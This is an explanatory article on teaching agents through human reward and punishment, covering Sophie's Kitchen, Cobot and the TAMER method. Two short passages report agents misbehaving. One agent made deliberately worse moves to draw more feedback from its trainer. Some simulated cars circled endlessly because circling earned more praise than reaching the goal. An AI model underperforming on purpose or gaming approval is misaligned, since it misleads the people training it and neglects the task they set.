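# Training robots and software agents with human reward and punishment

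## What does it mean to train an agent with reward and punishment?

In training with human feedback, a person teaches a robot or a computer program by telling it, while it acts, whether it is doing well or badly. The person, called the trainer, presses a key for "good" or "bad", says the word, or pats the robot on the head. The learner, called an agent, then changes what it does next. Nobody programs the task step by step or demonstrates it. Researchers began to build such systems in some number around 2000, taking much of the idea from dog trainers.

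Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, put a simple version online. A cartoon dog stands in the middle of the screen. Every two seconds a rat appears at one of twelve points, three along each edge, and the dog runs toward one of the four edges. If it picks the right edge, it chases the rat off; if not, the rat gets into the field. The trainer can then reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The program starts with no information about where to run, so at first roughly three runs in four go wrong. From the trainer's feedback, it gradually learns which direction the trainer approves for each of the twelve points, and the dog begins to run the right way. One participant explained their method: "I just punished the dog if they went to the wrong side."

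In most tasks, an agent's actions affect the situations it faces later, but in the rat game, where the dog runs has no effect on where the next rat comes from. In Tetris, a badly placed piece stays on the board and makes later pieces harder to place. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people train a Tetris player in sessions of about 15 minutes, using "p" for positive and "n" for negative. While one piece fell, the trainer judged where the previous one had landed. To judge well, the trainer had to consider how that placement would affect the rest of the game.

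### Reinforcement learning on nine squares

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with tasks like Tetris, in which each choice changes the situation for the next one. A much smaller example with all the same parts is a robot moving on a three-by-three grid of floor squares. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a charging dock in the top right.

The square the robot stands on is the state, and its possible moves (up, down, left, right) are its actions. After each move it receives the environment reward, a number coded by the task's designer. The reward is 10 for entering the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for anything else. The robot's rule for choosing a move on each square is its policy, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

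The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each move it is delayed. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one move later and 8.1 if it comes two moves later; with γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The action value, Q, of a move is the total discounted reward the robot can expect after making it. The dock is four moves from the starting corner, so the best first move has a Q of 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

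The robot has to find these values out. Q-learning, a standard method, starts with a table of guesses, say zero everywhere, and corrects one entry after each move:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q on the next square − old Q)

The part in brackets is the error, the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and its entry in the table. The learning rate α, here 0.5, sets how much of that difference to close. The first time the robot happens to step from the top middle square into the dock, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (10 + 0 − 0) = 5. Nothing else in the table changes. The dock's reward reaches one square further back only on a later run, when the robot steps from the top left square to the top middle one and the entry for that move rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

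Before any of this can happen, the robot must reach the dock by chance. If it always took the move with the highest Q, it might also stick forever to the first route that earned any reward. So learners explore by making a random move every so often.

Value spreads backwards slowly in this scheme, so researchers speed it up with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states or actions. When a reward arrives, the agent credits everything in the record, giving the most to the latest entry and less to each earlier one.

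Both devices stem from the problem of credit assignment, deciding which past actions a reward refers to. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives checkers as the textbook example. The reward is zero until the game ends, so the learner has to work out which of dozens of moves led to the win or loss.

### Why bring in a person?

Knox and colleagues observe that an agent learning from scratch by trial and error often needs hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials. Outside a simulator, these trials take time and can cause damage. A robotic car can't learn to stay on a mountain road by driving off it a thousand times. Faster computers don't help much, because a robot that acts ten times a second needs about 17 minutes to collect ten thousand samples, however fast its processor is.

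In one experiment, human training helped agents learn faster at first but did not lead to better final performance. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) compared Tetris agents trained by people with four programs that learned on their own. By the third game, the human-trained agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best of the other four cleared 5, and the remaining three played at random until game 100 or later. But after 3,000 games of practice, the strongest self-taught program cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, while the human-trained agents had already peaked.

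Many tasks also come without a coded reward. Good driving means staying on the road, avoiding obstacles and keeping a decent speed, and it is hard to balance these properly in a single number. If the agent serves a particular person, the right behaviour may be whatever that person likes.

People who can't program can still train an agent with reward and punishment. Matthew Taylor, one of the researchers behind the cartoon dog, would like everyone to be able to program but doubts that it will happen, so he wants a way for people to train robots without it, as he told Neuroscience News in *Animal Training Techniques Teach Robots New Tricks*. A person can also give an agent advice in the form of rules or demonstrate the task by remote control, but advice often had to be written in a formal language, and some machines, such as a simulated helicopter, take an expert to steer. To give feedback,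 a trainer only needs to be able to tell good behaviour from bad, and as Knox and colleagues put it, "everyone's a critic". They also argue that criticising takes less mental effort than steering, which is plausible, but they don't measure it.

### From the clicker to the robot dog

The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the study of reward and punishment its modern form in the 1930s. He used the term operant conditioning for controlling the consequences of an animal's voluntary behaviour to change how often it occurs. A consequence that makes the behaviour more frequent is a reward, and one that makes it less frequent is a punishment. The trainer can reward or punish by adding something or by taking something away, which gives four combinations.

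| | Reward: the behaviour becomes more frequent | Punishment: the behaviour becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding ("positive")** | Something pleasant: the dog sits and gets a treat | Something unpleasant: the dog jumps up and gets a scolding |
| **Removing ("negative")** | Something unpleasant: the dog stops pulling and the lead goes slack | Something pleasant: the dog bites and loses its toy |

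The term "negative reward" can confuse people who move between behavioural psychology and reinforcement learning. In Skinner's tradition, it means the trainer removes something unpleasant, which encourages the behaviour, whereas in reinforcement learning it is a number below zero that discourages the behaviour.

An interface with two keys lets a trainer use more than the top row of the table. Withholding "good" after pressing it for every correct move is close to taking a toy away, and Loftin and colleagues treat it that way. They add that dog trainers have found fewer unwanted side effects when they rely on treats than when they add punishments.

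Clicker training, the best-known application of Skinner's work to pets, uses a small device that makes a sharp sound. Keller and Marian Breland were the first to train dogs with one, a tin toy cricket, according to Behavior Analysis History's *Modern Training and Clicker Training for Pet Owners*. The click means nothing to a dog until the trainer has followed it with a treat some 20 to 50 times. After that it announces that a treat is coming, and it can mark a movement much more precisely than a biscuit can. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer clicks first for any turn of the head to the right, later only for a turn of the body, and hands over the treat when the dog completes the circle. Psychologists call this stepwise raising of the standard "shaping". (Reward shaping, in reinforcement learning, is something else: adding an extra reward to the environment reward to speed up learning.)

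Roboticists had copied the stepwise method by the late 1990s. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, a 1997 article, describes a mobile robot that learned several different tasks from the same built-in behaviour. In *Robotic clicker training*, Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) applied the clicker method to AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

AIBO came with many ready-made behaviours, some of which owners almost never saw. The task was to bring out a rare one and attach a command to it. Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent on the method, *Training of autonomous robots*, gives an example in which the trainer wants the robot to dig. The spoken word "good" serves as the click, and "Bravo!" or a pat on the head as the treat. The trainer stays silent while the robot stands up, walks, and kicks with its left front leg. When it sits down, which digging requires, the trainer says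 "good". The robot then tries things it can do while sitting. It gets no response when it pushes with both front legs, but it gets a "good" when it lifts the left one as if to wave. After a few more attempts it scratches the ground, and the trainer says "Bravo!" and then the command word. This creates a small credit assignment problem, because the word could mean digging alone or the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. The robot first performs the whole sequence, and if no "Bravo!" follows, it tries a shorter one.

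Neither word had any value to the robot beyond what its designers had programmed. Recharging its battery would have been a more natural reward, but impractical. "Good" made the robot search among behaviours close to the one it had just performed, as in the children's game of hot and cold, rather than try to collect as many "goods" as possible. In a variant of the method, "good" also raised the probability that the robot would make the same transition again, which is closer to what Skinner had in mind.

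At about the same time, *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg et al., 2002) applied clicker training to an animated dog, which learned sequences of actions and associated them with spoken cues. Both projects showed that clicker training could work on artificial agents, but gave little evidence of how well it worked. People who tried the AIBO method treated it as a game and competed to teach the oddest trick, but Kaplan and Oudeyer gave no success rates, and Knox and Stone later complained that neither project had an explicit measure of performance.

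Roboticists still borrow methods from dog training, but not all of these use reward. In *Teaching Robots Like Dogs*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) use luring, in which the trainer leads the animal into position. One person guides a four-legged robot with a rod while another gives gestures and spoken commands, and nobody tells the robot "good" or "bad". The robot then practises in a simulated copy of the scene. With less than an hour of human guidance data, it succeeded in 97% of trials across six navigation tasks, including jumping over a box.

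### A reward, a judgement or a message?

Suppose the designer of the nine-square floor replaces the coded reward with a human trainer. The robot moves up from its starting corner, and the trainer presses "good". What should the program do with that press?

The program can treat the press as a reward to collect. It turns "good" into +1, uses that number in place of the 10 in the Q-learning formula, and still maximises the discounted total. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal's 2006 agent in a virtual kitchen worked roughly this way, adding human reward to the environment reward. The approach needs no new theory because the human is just another source of reward. But it assumes that trainers give approval the way a game gives points, so the behaviour that leads to more approval is the better one.

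The program can also treat the press as a judgement to predict. A checkers teacher may frown at a move that loses no piece, because the teacher sees the loss coming five moves later. If trainers look ahead like this, the press already reflects a move's later consequences, and an agent that adds up future presses counts them twice. Knox and Stone therefore had their agent learn a human-reward model, H, which predicts the feedback that each action would receive. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction, which in the grid means that γ is 0. At this stage, Knox and colleagues labelled the idea that trainers look ahead a conjecture. Knox and Stone also knew that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves, so H has to keep adjusting to them.

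Loftin and colleagues instead treat each press as evidence about the behaviour the trainer has in mind, allowing for the trainer sometimes hitting the wrong key. Suppose the four directions start out equally likely to be the right one, and the trainer misjudges one move in ten. A single "good" for moving up raises the probability that up is right from 25% to 75%. A second "good", on a later visit to the same square, raises it to about 96%. The presses make the program more certain that up is right, but they don't increase the move's value. On this view, the other two readings are wrong to treat the press as a quantity.

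The difference also affects the instructions given to trainers. Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers that they could press a key several times to make the feedback stronger. In the rat game, only the last press after each run counted, so trainers could correct a mistake at once. Loftin and colleagues also doubted that extra presses measure how good the agent's behavior is, since they may just as well come from frustration.

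Programs differ even more in how they treat silence, when the trainer gives neither reward nor punishment. A program that collects reward may record silence as zero, so the value it assigns to a once-praised action gradually falls toward zero when the trainer stops responding to it. Knox and Stone's agent skips the update, because an action without a label gives the model no training data. For a program that interprets feedback as messages, silence can mean "right" or "wrong", depending on the trainer's habits. AIBO's designers had set a fixed rule that the robot would try something else when the trainer said nothing.

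## How do people actually teach an agent?

Any program that learns from "good" and "bad" has to assume something about what people mean by them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab tested some of these assumptions by watching people teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Several robots and game characters already learned from human reward, but the researchers believed that nobody had reported directly on how people teach them.

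### Baking a cake with one slider

Sophie stands in the middle of the kitchen, facing a shelf, a table or an oven. The flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and baking tray all start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object, and can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, Sophie has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), gives one way to do this in 28 actions. The kitchen has around 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each.

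Sophie learned by ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and γ at 0.75. The environment reward included a penalty of 0.04 for every state short of the goal, which favours short routes. Disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, carried a penalty of 1 and sent Sophie back to the start. With γ this low, a reward of 1 for the finished cake would be discounted to about 0.0004 at the first of 28 actions, so for much of the route Sophie had little guidance except the trainer's feedback.

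The trainer had a slider. Dragging the mouse up made a green bar, dragging it down made a red one, and letting go sent Sophie a number between −1 and 1. Sophie kept acting in the meantime, and if several rewards arrived during one action, only the last counted. Trainers could also click on an object before dragging, and were told that this meant "this is what I'm talking about". But the program ignored the object and treated every reward alike, because the researchers had added the option only to see what people would do with it.

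Eighteen people played. Their ratings of their own experience with machine learning varied a lot and averaged 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average. Each person trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenter then had Sophie bake alone and paid the trainer between $5 and $10, depending on how far it got. All but one of them taught Sophie the task. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the project's web page at the MIT Media Lab, adds that the trainers' strategies greatly affected how long it took. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analysis covers only 13 people.

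### Hints, praise and second thoughts

In reinforcement learning, a reward always refers to something that has already happened, but many of Sophie's trainers used rewards to show what they wanted Sophie to do next. Object rewards meant as feedback should have gone to the object Sophie had just used, but eight trainers gave fewer than half of theirs to that object.

The clearest evidence that trainers use rewards to suggest the next action comes from the empty bowl and tray. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded one of these while it was on the shelf. A reward for flour on the shelf could be praise for Sophie having just put it away. But no sensible way of making a cake involves putting an empty bowl back on the shelf, so a reward for the bowl there can only mean "pick this up". Several trainers said in interviews that they were indicating the next object to use.

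Q-learning can't use such a hint. Suppose Sophie turns to the shelf and the trainer gives the bowl a full reward, hoping Sophie will take it. The program credits the reward to the turn, raising that action's Q-value by about 0.3, and the Q-value of picking up the bowl doesn't change. If Sophie then reaches for the eggs, the trainer has good reason to think Sophie is ignoring the hint.

It is harder to say how common these anticipatory rewards are in general. Letting people click on objects encourages them to point at the one they want. Trainers may also have meant some of their plain rewards as hints, but the logs can't show which ones.

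Trainers also gave more reward than punishment. On average, 69.8% of the rewards they gave were positive. Most trainers favored reward even in the first quarter of the session, long before Sophie behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that Sophie was earning more praise as it improved. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Trainers may also have felt bad about punishing it, or wanted to encourage it.

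Another possible reason is that punishment appeared to do nothing. A Q-learner lowers the value of the punished action, but the effect shows only when the agent next reaches the same state, which can take a long time. Trainers who saw no reaction may have stopped punishing. Individual trainers also differed from the average. The participant in the rat game who "just punished the dog" for going the wrong way would have been unusual here.

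Finally, the trainers changed how they taught as they worked out how Sophie learned. They gave 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and the rate rose through the first three quarters. Many told the interviewers that they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. They described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of how Q-learning looks to an observer, because the agent wanders about, fails and starts again before it suddenly improves. Many also tried object rewards early on and later dropped them because the rewards "did not seem to be working", which was correct.

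This pattern suits Q-learning badly because, as Thomaz and colleagues point out, early rewards help it more than late ones. It also limits how far the study's results apply to other agents. If people adapt to the learner, then 69.8% and 0.77 describe only how 18 people taught this Q-learner in this kitchen. For example, people might well have punished a learner more if it had visibly reacted to punishment.

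### Rebuilding Sophie around its trainers

Thomaz changed the agent rather than writing stricter instructions. She first gave people a way to hint at what Sophie should try, separate from the rewards it learned from. They could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, which the instructions explained as "Pay attention to this!" Sophie paused for a second and a half before each action. If a yellow square appeared, it chose at random among the actions that involved that object, and otherwise it still relied on its Q-values. The slider worked as before, except that people could no longer give object rewards.

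Thomaz first trained 20 agents herself, half of them with guidance, on a simplified task that left out the stirring. Guidance reduced the number of actions needed by 39%. For ordinary players the reduction was 55%, possibly because an expert's consistent feedback had left less to improve. Judging from the statistics, only 28 players took part in this comparison.

With guidance, Sophie also spent 72% of its time in good kitchen states, up from 60%. Thomaz counted a state as good if it lay on a route to the cake that was at most 25% longer than the shortest one.

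Two things make the gain look larger than it is. A yellow square on the tray gives Sophie information that a slider can't, so the experiment doesn't show that Sophie learned better from the same feedback. Thomaz also counted actions, which leaves out the time spent pausing before each one. Sophie took an average of 368 actions with guidance, and at a second and a half each, the pauses add up to about nine minutes.

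The second change was to how Sophie responded to punishment. A trainer who says "no" usually means that the last action was wrong, but often also that the learner should put things right. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal) therefore argues that negative feedback is partly about future actions. In the new version, a reward below −0.25 still lowered the Q-value, but it also made Sophie undo the last action if possible. Sophie could turn back, put down what it had picked up, or pick up what it had put down, but it couldn't undo actions such as adding eggs to the batter.

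Thomaz put this version online and collected data from 97 people. The table compares its results with those of ordinary players in the guidance experiment.

| Average per player | Lab: feedback only | Lab: with guidance | Online: feedback only | Online: with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
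| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

Undoing mainly prevented failures, which fell by 37%. The 12% drop in actions needed could easily be chance (p = 0.095), but Sophie reached its first success in 21% fewer actions, a statistically significant difference. For a robot that can break things, fewer failures may matter more than speed. These percentages are a poor way to rank the two changes because the starting points differ so much. Players with feedback alone needed 816 actions in the lab and only 256 online, so the online game was probably easier, or players stopped training sooner.

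Thomaz's third change was meant to show trainers when Sophie was unsure, so that they would help it then. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each of the actions it currently rated best. It looked only once if one action was clearly best, and from one object to the next if there were several.

More than 75 people played online, and the timing of their hints differed with and without the gaze. When Sophie had three or more equally good options, the share of hints rose from 36% without the gaze to 48% with it. When it had three or fewer, the share fell from 85% to 79%. (Both groups include cases with exactly three options, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) Thomaz concludes that gaze improved people's guidance. But each look took a second, so trainers had more time to step in when Sophie had more options to look at, and they may have been responding to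 the longer pause as much as to the gaze. The comparison covers only when people gave hints, not whether Sophie learned any faster.

A test with Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face, gives the idea some support. People taught it the names of three buttons by speaking and pointing, then had it switch them all on. The work went more efficiently, and errors did less harm, when the robot used looks and gestures to show what it had understood. However, the people in this test gave names and commands, not rewards.

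If trainers can see what an agent is about to do, they can object before it acts. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of Knox and Stone's agent, built for a humanoid robot called Nexi, that accepts feedback on intended actions as well as past ones. People already scold a child or a dog that seems about to do something dangerous. A robot that can learn from such warnings can learn to avoid a dangerous action without first causing an accident.

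The last addition was a separate way for trainers to encourage Sophie. If they had been using some of their praise to motivate it, they might stop mixing motivation into their feedback once they had another way to express it. Thomaz and Breazeal's article *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, which has the same title as the thesis, describes the new channel as a test of whether people wanted a separate way to give encouragement. The learning program didn't yet distinguish encouragement from ordinary reward.

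Thomaz and Breazeal reported five kitchen experiments in a 2008 journal article, which MacQuarrie (2012) summarises. In one of them, apparently the test of this channel, players could direct a reward at Sophie itself instead of at the kitchen in general, and positive and negative rewards evened out in number. That fits the idea that part of the surplus praise was encouragement, but people may also have stopped punishing because punishment had no visible effect. MacQuarrie notes that the ability to undo actions helped participants feel that Sophie wasn't ignoring their negative rewards, so both explanations may be partly right.

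### Five months in a chat room

Sophie's trainers came to a laboratory for one session and earned more if they taught well, while Cobot's trainers were unpaid and taught it over months as they chatted with their friends. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world founded in 1990, where users typed what they said and did. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people.

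In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues wanted the agent to act unprompted without annoying people. Every few minutes, it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users, comment on the mood in the room, or raise a topic in one of four ways, such as quoting the sports pages of the Boston Globe. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone announces a feeling, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in.

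Users could reward or punish Cobot with a command at any time. Cobot also treated a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. It credited any feedback to its latest unprompted action. This was sometimes wrong, because Cobot also answered questions and users might have been reacting to an answer. Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined those of the people present, so that one enthusiast couldn't decide how it behaved for everybody.

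Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. By comparison, Sophie's trainers gave roughly three rewards for every four actions. Cobot's feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, called User M in the study, gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

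For most users, Cobot learned almost nothing and kept choosing among the nine actions more or less at random, because they had given too little feedback and perhaps had no strong preferences. It learned a good deal from a few devoted users. User M loved roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned from User M chose them 99% of the time. When User M came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably toward roll calls. User S, who gave feedback only 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for that user chose them 38% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

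By the usual measure, average reward per action, however, Cobot got worse over the five months. The total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments, also fell, so users weren't simply switching from praise to blame. Users M and S also gave feedback less often over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

Isbell and colleagues suggest that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot, and that its novelty wore off. Their strongest evidence for the first explanation is the behaviour of just two people, and the logs don't show whether users stopped out of contentment or boredom. They also consider it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment in LambdaMOO. Still, they have good reason to reject average reward as a measure of success here, because it counted against Cobot when satisfied users stopped giving feedback.

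Thomaz and her colleagues knew of the Cobot result and expected their own trainers to tire as well, but they found the opposite. The two results hardly contradict each other, because the settings differ in many ways. Sophie cooked badly at first, the trainers had a definite task to finish, and they were paid according to the outcome. Cobot's users had no such goal and nothing to gain except a more amusing chat room. Sophie's trainers may also have stopped too early for a decline to appear. The researchers report the rising trend only for the first three quarters of the session, not for the last, when Sophie was closest to baking the cake alone.

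### Getting more out of the trainer

When trainers stop giving feedback, for whatever reason, an agent that learns only from them stops learning. In an experiment in *How Humans Teach Agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues countered this by having an agent deliberately choose actions it rated lower when its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The mistakes brought more feedback. This works in a game, but few people would want a household robot to perform worse on purpose.

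Li, Hung and colleagues tried to hold trainers' attention without such mistakes in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013). In a study with 51 people, one version of the interface showed trainers how well the agent was performing and another showed how uncertain it was. Both got people to train longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display led to better agents. The researchers suspect that people work on whatever number they can see, so trainers who saw the agent's uncertainty tried to reduce it instead of improving the agent's play. Designers who copy Sophie's gaze may therefore get more feedback without teaching the agent any more.

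More recent work has moved from volunteers at a screen to children in front of robots. Tarakli (2026), in a doctoral thesis on teachable robots in education, found that children engaged more when teaching a robot than when practicing on their own, and in some cases remembered the material better. A separate controlled study in the thesis found that deeper involvement in the teaching made people feel more invested in the robot, but whether they viewed it positively depended heavily on how it behaved and how transparent it was. While Thomaz gave trainers extra buttons for things they couldn't express with a slider, Tarakli proposes a system called ECLAIR, which lets children talk to the robot naturally and has the robot interpret their varied feedback.

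## How can an agent learn from approval alone?

Knox and Stone called their method TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent ignores any environment reward, such as the points in a game. Only the trainer decides what counts as good behaviour, so two people can teach the same robot different habits, and a trainer can change their mind halfway through.

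The agent acts while the trainer watches. If the trainer presses a key, the program turns the press into a number and uses it to label the agent's action and the state in which the agent took it. A regression model, which is a statistical model that predicts a number, learns from these labelled examples to predict the trainer's feedback. This model is called the human-reward model, or H. Before each move, the program uses H to predict the feedback for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. These steps repeat for as long as the agent runs.

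On the nine-square floor, H can be a table like the one in Q-learning, with an entry for each move on each square. After each press, the program corrects one entry:

new H = old H + α × (feedback − old H)

Unlike the Q-learning formula, this one has no term for the value of the next square. Suppose α is 0.5 and the robot moves up from its starting corner. If the trainer presses "good", worth +1, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 0.5, and a second "good" on a later run raises it to 0.75. If the robot then moves back down and the trainer presses "bad", the entry for moving down falls from 0 to −0.5. The next time the robot reaches the square above the corner, it picks one of the other moves, which are still at 0.

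After the trainer presses "good" four times, once for each move on a shortest route, the robot reaches the dock on every later run. The Q-learner had to reach the dock by chance and then needed several more runs before the reward affected its first move.

TAMER agents also learned without random exploratory moves. When trainers dislike an action, they punish it until the agent predicts less reward for it than for some other action, which the agent then tries. But Knox and Stone note that if the trainer doesn't know a better action exists, the agent may never try it.

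### From nine squares to a Tetris board

A table would not work for Tetris because the board has 200 cells and more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states. H therefore has to predict feedback for boards that the agent has never seen. Knox and Stone described each board by 22 numbers, including the heights of the ten columns, the maximum height, the nine differences between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). For each possible placement of a piece, the program calculates how these numbers would change, multiplies each change by a weight, and adds the results to get the predicted feedback.

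Each press then corrects the weights. Suppose the weights are all zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the agent places a piece that creates two holes. The trainer presses "bad", which changes the weight for holes to 0.1 × (−1) × 2, or −0.2. Leaving aside the other 21 numbers, H now predicts −0.6 for any placement that would create three holes, anywhere on the board. A few minutes of feedback can therefore affect play in many different positions.

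H must predict feedback from the action as well as the state. Knox and colleagues also tried predicting it from the state alone, and the agent learned almost nothing. Their explanation is that the trainer would then have to rank all the states against one another, whereas with actions in the model, the best action in each state only has to rank above the others. For the same reason, H doesn't need to predict the size of the feedback correctly, as long as it puts the actions in the order the trainer would. This helps because H rarely learns the right sizes from a short session with small corrections.

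### Why look no further than the next press?

An agent that chooses actions by the next press alone is using a discount factor of 0. This would usually work very badly with a coded reward. The robot on the nine squares, for example, earns 0 for every move except the last, so it would have no basis for preferring one first move to another.

Knox and Stone argue that a trainer's key press carries different information from a coded reward, which covers only what has just happened. A trainer who watches the agent judges an action partly by where they expect it to lead. The feedback is delayed only by the time the trainer takes to judge the action and press a key. It therefore resembles an action value, Q, more than an ordinary reward. *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, describes it as a noisy sample of the long-term reward that the trainer expects to follow. If that is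 right, H can be used in place of Q, and learning H is an ordinary prediction problem, which is much easier than reinforcement learning.

Other designers had already moved some way in this direction, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone (2014) point out in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward. With human trainers, however, Cobot's designers used 0.7 and Sophie's used 0.75. Another project with human trainers used 0.99, but its agent acted every five milliseconds, so feedback one second in the future counted for only about 13% of its value.

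Knox and colleagues took the success of the Tetris agent as support for the argument, but an agent can succeed for other reasons. Knox and Stone tested the argument more directly by using recorded feedback from 19 trainers of a simulated car to train agents that counted all future feedback in full. Every one of these agents got the worst possible score, apparently because driving in circles earned more praise than reaching the goal. This is a good reason to ignore future feedback, but it doesn't show that trainers foresee the consequences of actions, since they may simply praise freely. These trainers had also taught agents that ignored future feedback (γ = 0), and may have adapted their feedback to them.

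Looking only at the next press also has a drawback, because H records which moves the trainer likes but not what they are for. If someone puts a cabinet in the robot's way, an agent that has learned that the dock is valuable can plan another route if it has a map of the floor. A TAMER agent has only its record of approved moves, so the trainer may have to return to approve the detour move by move. Knox and Stone concede that the method forces the trainer to micromanage.

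### Which action was the press about?

In Tetris, trainers judge one placement while the next piece falls, so the program can safely credit the press to that placement. Many tasks move too fast for this. In mountain car, a standard test problem, a simulated car in a valley between two hills has to reach the top of the right-hand one. It can't drive straight up, so it has to go back and forth to build momentum. About every 150 milliseconds, it accelerates left, accelerates right or does neither. By the time a trainer reacts to one action, the car has taken others.

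An ordinary eligibility trace would give the most credit to the latest action, which the trainer can't have reacted to yet. Knox and Stone instead assigned credit using human reaction times. In 1984, the psychologist William Hockley had published measurements of how long people take to search a display for an item and press a button, which resembles watching an agent and judging it. Almost nobody responds in the first 0.2 seconds or so. After that, responses quickly become common and then tail off. Knox and colleagues proposed describing the delay with a gamma distribution, a curve with roughly this shape. For mountain car, Knox and Stone made the simpler assumption that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely.

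The program gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the press referred to it. That probability is the part of the delay distribution that falls within the time the action lasted. Suppose the car is rolling left and accelerates left for two steps, which the trainer likes, then right for two steps. The trainer's "good" arrives just as the fourth step ends.

| Time before the press | Action | Time within the 0.2–0.6 s window | Credit |
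|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45–0.60 s | Accelerate left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.30–0.45 s | Accelerate left | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.15–0.30 s | Accelerate right | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0–0.15 s | Accelerate right | none | 0 |

Accelerating left gets 0.75 of the credit and accelerating right gets 0.25. Assume that H treats all four steps as the same state, that both its predictions start at 0, and that the learning rate is 0.2. The feedback is 1 and the prediction is 0, so the error is 1. The program changes each action's prediction by the learning rate times the error times that action's credit. The prediction for accelerating left rises to 0.15 and that for accelerating right to 0.05. Some praise has gone to the wrong action, but the car now favors accelerating left. If it then accelerates left for a while and the trainer presses "good" again, all the credit goes to accelerating left, and its prediction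 rises to 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.32.

The calculation assumes that each press refers to a single action. Knox and Stone admitted that this would sometimes be wrong, but they expected little harm because the program spreads the credit over neighbouring actions. Researchers still use the method. The agent in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) divides feedback among recent actions with a gamma curve and skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback.

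### What nine Tetris trainers and nineteen drivers achieved

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five of them well versed in AI and four with no background in computer science. They practised twice before the ten-game run that counted. Nobody told them how the agent learned, but the instructions from Knox and Stone suggested tactics. One was to punish anything connected with a habit the trainer disliked. Another, for when the agent wasn't doing what the trainer wanted, was to punish more and praise less until the desired move appeared, and then reward it heavily. The best trainer could choose between Russian vodka and a dinner as a prize. People without this coaching and incentive might do worse.

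The human-trained agents averaged 66 lines by the third game, far more than the published self-taught programs, though one version of Jan Ramon and Kurt Driessens's program cleared about 42 in its third game. They rejected that version because it had lost the skill by the fifth game and never recovered. The human-trained agents showed no such collapse, but they had less opportunity for one because most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and from then on their agents no longer changed.

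Later experiments with students in Austin showed how much the results depend on the trainer. In one, 27 students knew that they were teaching a Tetris agent, and eight of their agents couldn't clear even ten lines per game. In another, with 79 students, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested the agents after 720 moves of training. Forty-seven cleared more than 100 lines per game, while 23 cleared one line at most. Some of these agents were designed to make bad moves during training, which may have added to the failures, but the 27 students' agents were not. With results this divided, an average is a poor guide to what any one trainer can expect.

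The study compared the 27 students with another 30 who believed that they were criticising a recording of an agent, and that nothing they pressed would affect it. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well, although the researchers had expected this belief to change how people gave feedback. The result fits the idea that a press is a judgement of the action, since people who weren't trying to teach gave feedback that was about as useful.

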